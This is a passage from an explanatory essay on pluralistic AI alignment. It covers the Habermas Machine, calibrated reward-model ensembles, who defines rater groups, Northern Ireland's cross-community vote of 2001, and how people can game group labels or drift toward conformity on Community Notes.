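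The researchers also used groups to check the system's fairness. They sorted each discussion's participants into a majority and a minority by whether they agreed with the position in question, then measured how closely the group statement resembled each side's opinions. The first statements reflected the two sides roughly in proportion to their size, while the revised statements gave the minority more than its share. This measure only compares text, so it doesn't show that people in the minority approved of the result.

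Critics also object to the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Palomo Hernández that the target, the training data and the method of combining preferences all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. The Habermas Machine's designers chose to look for endorsement, but they could have aimed for a clear account of what people disagree about.

### Reward models that disagree as people do

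Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, take a different approach and preserve disagreement instead of rewarding agreement. They train several reward models, each with a weight, and ask the set to reproduce how people's choices divide. If 60 percent of annotators prefer a direct answer to one with caveats, reward models with 60 percent of the total weight should prefer it too. The error is the average, over pairs of answers, of

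(weighted share of reward models preferring the first answer − share of annotators preferring it)²

The method needs no groups and no record of who made which choice, but it does need several people to judge the same pair. Training on a single pooled reward model can exaggerate majority preferences. Developers can avoid this by training a separate language model on each of the method's reward models.

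A small set of reward models can be enough. Halpern and colleagues prove that how many are needed depends on the error developers will accept, not on the number of annotators. If you picked k annotators at random and gave each a reward model that matched their preferences exactly, the expected error would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 reward models, the bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical miss of 10 percentage points.

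In practice nobody knows the annotators' full preferences, so the researchers build the set one model at a time. The first reward model learns to match the vote shares, and each later one learns from the remaining errors. After each addition, the algorithm adjusts all the weights. On four datasets, sets of two to four models had lower error than any single reward model that picks one winner per pair could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

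That benchmark is fairly easy to beat, since a model that must always pick one winner cannot represent a 60 to 40 split. The vote shares were also rough, because two of the datasets averaged about four human annotators per pair, and the "annotators" in the largest dataset were scores from other models.

Reward models can match how people split on every pair of options without matching real people. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) compares two populations that rank three options, a, b and c. In the first, each option comes first, second and third equally often. In the second, half the people rank the options a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. If all six orders are equally common in the first population, both populations split 50 to 50 on every pair.

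Two equally weighted reward models, one ranking the options a, b, c and the other c, b, a, would therefore have zero error for either population. In the first population, a third of the people like b best, yet neither reward model ranks it first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and the remedy, as with inferring groups, is to ask people about more than two answers at a time. Blair and colleagues' scores similarly can't distinguish a population with many different opinions from one with two opposed camps.

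Developers also have to decide which reward models are too extreme to keep. Halpern and colleagues measure how often each model disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator, and show that removing the outliers need not increase the error much. But this measure doesn't distinguish an extreme view from an ordinary minority view. Suppose that 90 percent of annotators agree on everything and the other 10 percent always choose the opposite. The majority's reward model disagrees with a random annotator 10 percent of the time, and the minority's 90 percent of the time. If developers remove any model that disagrees more than five times as often as the best one, the minority is left with no reward model, yet the average error rises only to 0.01.

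Someone must still decide what a user sees once the set is finished. The system can show several answers, merge them into one, let users choose a model, or pick a model at random according to the weights. Merging brings back the question of what counts as common ground, and letting users choose gives up on agreement between them. Halpern and colleagues add that on highly contested subjects a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than any of these.

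### Who is in the pool

All of these methods take a set of people as given. *Deep mechanism design* points out that researchers who train AI on human preferences must decide which groups' preferences to sample and how to combine them. Calibration is especially sensitive to the sample because it reproduces the annotators' proportions. If four-fifths of the annotators are under 45, then on questions that divide people by age, four-fifths of the weight will go to reward models that side with the younger group. The minimum rule would at least give both sides an equal say.

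Tessler and colleagues trained the Habermas Machine with 2,110 people from a British crowdsourcing site. People over 65 were underrepresented, but the machine performed equally well with a later sample that matched the British population. This is reassuring about the average participant, though the researchers say that checking particular subgroups would take separate tests.

Small discussion groups can also miss minority views. If 10 percent of the public holds a view, 59 percent of randomly chosen groups of five will contain nobody who holds it, and the machine's statements can't reflect an opinion that no one in the group has written down. Tessler and colleagues suggest reaching larger numbers in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then combine the tables' statements in clusters of ten.

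This plan would bring back a fixed set of groups, because someone has to assign the seats. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 residents share a minority view. If they are spread evenly, there are three of them at each table, and a majority could outvote them at all 100 tables. If they are seated together, they fill 30 tables and three of the ten clusters, so their view reaches the last round intact.

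## Who should decide the groups, and can the choice be gamed?

When a thousand residents use the Habermas Machine, whoever assigns them to groups can decide whether a minority's view reaches the last round. Other methods give similar power to whoever lists the groups, writes the form or supplies the comments. Developers could make these decisions themselves, use legal categories, ask the people affected, or base the decisions on data. These options differ most in whether someone the system has put in the wrong group or left out can find out and object.

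### Developers and experts

Developers and researchers usually choose the groups now, and the choice is partly technical. Wu and Bodhwani want anyone who proposes finer groups to report how many people each one contains, compare coarse and fine results on the same questions, and test combinations of traits that the training data lacked. Most members of the public would need expert help to do this. Experts can also explain their choices, as Konya and colleagues did for the three groups in the peacebuilders' dialogue.

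But experts may choose the groups for which they already have data. Wu and Bodhwani classified 29 works by whose opinions they were meant to represent, counting a work more than once if it had several targets. Of the 38 entries, 17 were for countries or regions, 14 for demographic subgroups and 7 for whole populations. International surveys already sort answers by country, which probably explains part of this pattern.

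The philosophers Barman, Lohse and de Regt say in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (an essay, not the review of the same name) that a homogeneous team can try to imagine other people's perspectives, but is limited by what its members can conceive. Users can't tell that they are in the wrong group unless the team publishes its groups, and even then they have to complain to the company that put them there.

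### The law

Developers already borrow categories from discrimination law, where courts hear complaints. When OpenAI hired people to rate answers for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, its instructions listed protected classes, including race, religion, sex, age, disability, veteran status and genetic information. Raters used the list to flag requests for demeaning content, not to calculate group scores.

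A list like this reflects the country it comes from. Developers in India would probably want to add caste. The list also leaves out political party, even though Community Notes contributors divide mostly along political lines. Discrimination law exists to prevent mistreatment, so the characteristics it protects may not predict what people think of a chatbot's answers.

Someone fired for their religion can often sue their employer, but it is much less clear that anyone could sue because a training objective left out their group.

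### The people affected

Ovadya wants the affected populations to decide what recommendation systems should reward. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn also say the people a system affects should ideally decide how far it should bridge. They suggest combining citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people deliberate, with platforms such as Polis. Neither proposal has an assembly define the groups, but the same argument applies to that decision because the choice of groups determines whose disapproval can lower a score.

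Barman and colleagues propose a panel with diverse perspectives and values to set the principles for raters' instructions and monitor how raters follow them. They acknowledge that someone must first decide what makes the panel diverse enough, which leaves open the question of who defines the groups.

Random selection avoids part of this problem because it requires a list of people, not groups. But a random assembly of 100 has a 37 percent chance of including nobody from a community that is 1 percent of the population. Organisers can guarantee places for small communities, but then they have to choose the communities. Using Polis would also bring its clusters into the decision.

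When an assembly publishes its reasons, people can challenge specific ones. They also need a place to bring those challenges after the assembly disbands.

### The data

When groups are inferred from ratings, nobody has to decide in advance which social divisions matter, and the groups can change with the subject. Designers still choose the number of axes or clusters, though, and people may not know where the algorithm has put them.

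Community Notes is unusually open in this respect. X publishes its code and ratings, so a contributor who can program could estimate their own position. But a contributor who thinks that position is wrong can change it only by rating notes differently.

Wu and Bodhwani's advice suggests that auditors would use named characteristics, while learned patterns would capture differences within the named groups, though they don't propose one combined system. They want developers to test whether those patterns persist when the data is resampled, apply to new questions, and predict more than simple descriptions or a few earlier answers do. People should also confirm any label that developers attach to a pattern. Someone placed in the wrong group could then object both to their recorded characteristics and to the meaning of their inferred group.

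### Divides that a system shouldn't bridge

Choosing groups also means choosing which conflicts to bridge. Ovadya and Thorburn note that many people would refuse to bridge some divides because one side is abhorrent or doesn't respect human rights. If designers make a violent racist movement one of the groups, the minimum rule gives a low score to anything the movement dislikes. Others argue that destructive conflict can drive social change, so reducing it could protect an unjust status quo.

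Two sides can also agree at a third group's expense. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that people on the left and right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority. Suppose each party has 500 members, 20 of whom belong to that minority. If 70 percent of the other 480 members of each party like a demeaning joke and nobody in the minority does, the joke still gets 67 percent approval in both parties.

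Making the minority a separate group would reduce the joke's minimum score to zero, but it would also let the minority lower the score of anything else it disliked. Ovadya and Thorburn suggest adding constraints on what a system may bridge. A rule against demeaning content would be one such constraint, and it wouldn't change the scores of other outputs. Barman and colleagues suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an outer limit on acceptable values, since many countries accept it at least in law, though they say applying it wouldn't be simple.

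Even without an abhorrent group, bridging one divide may deepen another. Ovadya and Thorburn doubt that a formula can meaningfully balance such effects.

### A vote that depended on labels

Northern Ireland's Assembly has used a form of cross-group approval since long before anyone applied it to AI. Its members designate themselves as nationalists, who generally want a united Ireland, as unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, or as "Other". The law that defines cross-community support allows two tests:

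- more than half of all members voting, more than half of the nationalists voting and more than half of the unionists voting
- at least 60 percent of all members voting, 40 percent of the nationalists voting and 40 percent of the unionists voting

Members designated "Other" count toward the total but not toward either community's figure, so their votes can help meet only one of the three conditions in each test.

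In November 2001 the unionist David Trimble stood for re-election as First Minister, with the nationalist Mark Durkan as his deputy. They had to pass the first test. The first row below shows the votes reported in The Irish Times' *Trimble fails in bid to be re-elected First Minister*. The second row shows the same votes with three of the "Other" members counted as unionists.

| | Unionists in favour | Nationalists in favour | Others in favour | Total in favour |
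|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on 2 November | 29 of 59 (49%) | 38 of 38 | 5 of 5 | 72 of 102 (71%) |
| Same votes, three new labels | 32 of 62 (52%) | 38 of 38 | 2 of 2 | 72 of 102 (71%) |

Trimble lost because just under half the unionists supported him. He would have won under either the new labels or the second test alone.

The Alliance Party, whose members sat as "Other", had ruled out redesignating. Members also had to wait thirty days to change designation, according to The Irish Times' *Cliff hanger vote on First Minister set for next week*. Alliance then changed its mind, and The Independent reports that the Assembly agreed to let Alliance members declare themselves unionists temporarily. Opponents delayed the vote by at least a day with two petitions signed by 30 members, according to the record of the Northern Ireland Assembly (2001) for 6 November.

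Three Alliance members became unionists, and Trimble won with 31 of 60 unionist votes and all 38 nationalist ones, according to the journalist Anne Cadwallader. Without those three, he would have had 28 of 57 unionists, again 49 percent. The three later switched back. The Alliance Party's *Tough Decisions Leave Alliance with a Role* called the voting system "highly flawed" and said the party's members were risking their political identity for the common good.

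The next day, a member of the British Parliament called it deeply unsatisfactory that a candidate could win 70 percent of the vote and still fail (Hansard, 2001). But a simple majority would let one community outvote the other, which the system exists to prevent. *Reform of a Constitutional Fundamental* defends cross-community consent, arguing that calls to weaken it significantly don't reflect political reality.

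The political scientist Arend Lijphart distinguished predetermined groups, which a constitution names, from self-determined groups, which people form by choosing to organise together. Under proportional representation, for example, people can form a group by voting for the same party. Lijphart generally preferred self-determination because it doesn't force anyone into a group and lets new groups appear. Northern Ireland combines the two approaches, since the law names two communities and each Assembly member chooses a label.

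Groups that designers name before training are predetermined. Inferred clusters aren't self-determined either, because software assigns people to them without asking. Justified representation comes closer to Lijphart's preference for self-determined groups, because any large enough set of people can earn a claim to representation by approving the same item.

### Joining the other side

Alliance members changed labels in public, but on an anonymous form nobody would notice. In the earlier example, 76 of 80 people on one side and 4 of 20 on the other approve, so the score, which is the lower of the two approval rates, is 20 percent. If 16 supporters from the larger side claim to belong to the smaller one, the smaller side's approval rate becomes 20 of 36, or 56 percent. The larger side's rate is still 94 percent, so the score nearly triples even though nobody has changed their mind.

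Opponents of an output can use the same trick. If 15 of the 20 people in a small group approve of the output, 10 opponents who join the group can lower its approval rate from 75 to 50 percent. Small groups are the easiest targets because each new member changes the rate more.

Organisers could ask for proof of membership, but this would exclude people without documents and make participants easier to identify. They could also fix everyone's group before showing any outputs, which would prevent people from switching groups for a particular output but not from planning ahead when they choose a group. The Assembly's thirty-day wait had a similar effect until members changed the rule.

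### Shifting a learned axis

Inferred group membership is harder to fake because it depends on many ratings. But Ovadya and Thorburn expect adversaries to use fake or manipulated accounts against bridging systems, and they don't know whether such systems are more or less vulnerable than existing ones.

On Community Notes, a note that the left already likes gains little from additional left-wing accounts and far more from accounts that look right-wing. In the earlier example, a note scored 0.27 when all 15 left-wing raters and one of five right-wing raters found it helpful. Suppose a left-wing campaign controls four accounts that have imitated right-wing raters well enough for the algorithm to place them at −1. If all four rate the note Helpful, its score under the same assumptions rises to 0.42, above the threshold of 0.40.

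To build a convincing history, the accounts have to work against their own side by supporting notes that the right likes and rejecting notes that the left likes. X also has other safeguards against coordinated voting. But a rule that limits the influence of a crowd from one side still gives that crowd a reason to pose as the other side.

A larger campaign could try to change what the axis represents. If a coordinated group rated thousands of notes according to some other division, that division would have more influence on everyone's position. This would take many ratings on a platform the size of X, but far fewer in a small discussion. Where comments define the splits, participants can shift the weights by submitting more comments about one divide.

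### Raters who vote for the expected verdict

Honest contributors can distort a learned axis too, if the platform rewards them for agreeing with the result. In September 2022, Community Notes introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's final status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes.

Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, studied what happened next. They used public ratings from June 2022 to May 2023 and divided the period at 1 October 2022. For each week, they ran X's algorithm on all the data available up to that point. "Minority" in their study means raters on the less populated side of the learned axis, not members of an ethnic minority.

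The minority's share of raters fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent. Its members' average distance from the middle fell from 0.522 to 0.413, though the two uncertainty ranges overlap widely. People who had joined before the change moved 0.053 further toward the majority on the same scale than newcomers did. Among 1,202 people active both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and those predicted from the axis alone fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

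Minority raters also reduced the share of their ratings that went to controversial notes by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. The share of posts that received a note eventually rated Helpful rose less on controversial topics (from 6.1 to 12.6 percent) than on other topics (from 6.2 to 19.9 percent).

These results fit the idea that minority raters started to vote for the expected verdict and avoid subjects where they would be outvoted, but they don't prove it. The platform relaxed its definition of a helpful note at around the same time and made notes visible to all American users in October 2022. An influx of new raters could also have shifted everyone's position, since the algorithm calculates each rater's position relative to all the others. Comparing early users with newcomers addresses part of this problem. Alimohammadi and colleagues say the topic comparisons don't identify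 the cause.

They also model how conformity would affect the axis. Each person reports a mixture of their own judgment and the verdict they expect, and gives the expected verdict more weight on controversial notes. On average, the algorithm then estimates

estimated position = w × true position + (1 − w) × c

where w measures how much people rely on their own judgment and c is a constant on the majority's side. Suppose that w is 0.75, c is 0.3 and the minority has negative positions. A person at −0.5 then appears at −0.3, and anyone between −0.1 and zero appears to belong to the majority. Conformity therefore makes the minority look smaller as well as more moderate. It also biases the scores that decide which notes appear, and in the model more ratings don't remove this bias.

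Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable they are instead of by whether they agree with the verdict. The platform would fit its usual formula, measure the errors it makes for each rater, and fit it again with

weight = 1 / (average squared error for that rater)

A rater for whom the formula's predictions are typically off by 0.2 would get a weight of 25, and one for whom they are off by 0.4 would get 6.25. Someone who regularly disagrees with the majority could keep a high weight, because the formula already accounts for their side of the axis. On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this method reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7 percent and the median error by 28 percent.

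They prove that these weights give the most precise scores when people report honestly, but leave open whether the weights would make people more honest. The method would still penalise some kinds of disagreement. The formula estimates a note's quality from everyone's ratings, so a person who judges notes by a standard that neither side uses will have large errors and lose influence. A fake account that consistently imitates one side could have small errors and gain influence.

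Paid raters may face similar pressure. Barman and colleagues report that OpenAI selected InstructGPT's raters partly for agreement on which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers. Such tests remove careless workers, but they can also lead the remaining ones to guess what their employer wants.

### Checks that outsiders can use

Developers could start by publishing how they defined the groups, including the axis, where they divided it, how they assigned people, and each group's size and weight. Wu and Bodhwani also ask researchers to say whether they are estimating what a population thinks or deliberately giving some people more weight. A public description would let people see if their group is missing. Participants would also need a private way to check their own assignment, and someone with the authority to correct it if it is wrong.

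A second check is to recompute the results under several partitions. In the first section's example with 100 raters, this would show that answer A wins under the minimum rule only when the groups are parties, although it wouldn't show which choice of groups is right. Developers should list the partitions before they see the scores, because otherwise they could report only those that make the results look good. Rescoring a finished model's outputs takes fairly little work, but developers would have to train the model again to learn how it would have behaved with another partition.

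Developers could also let participants propose axes. A rater may know that a question divides tenants from landlords even if nobody on the design team has thought of it. Developers can then ask people which group they belong to and check whether the two groups' approval rates differ. Some axes that make no difference can appear to matter by chance. In 20 independent tests of such axes, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Developers should therefore repeat any promising test on new ratings.

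The last check is to report who fits no group, including people who declined to answer, people with too few ratings to place, and people whose ratings the formula predicts badly. Developers could publish how many people are in that last set and which outputs they like, instead of only giving them less weight. If many of them like the same outputs, the system may be missing an axis, but if their choices have nothing in common, they may just be rating carelessly. These counts leave out people who were never asked for ratings, so developers also need to compare their raters with the people who use the model.
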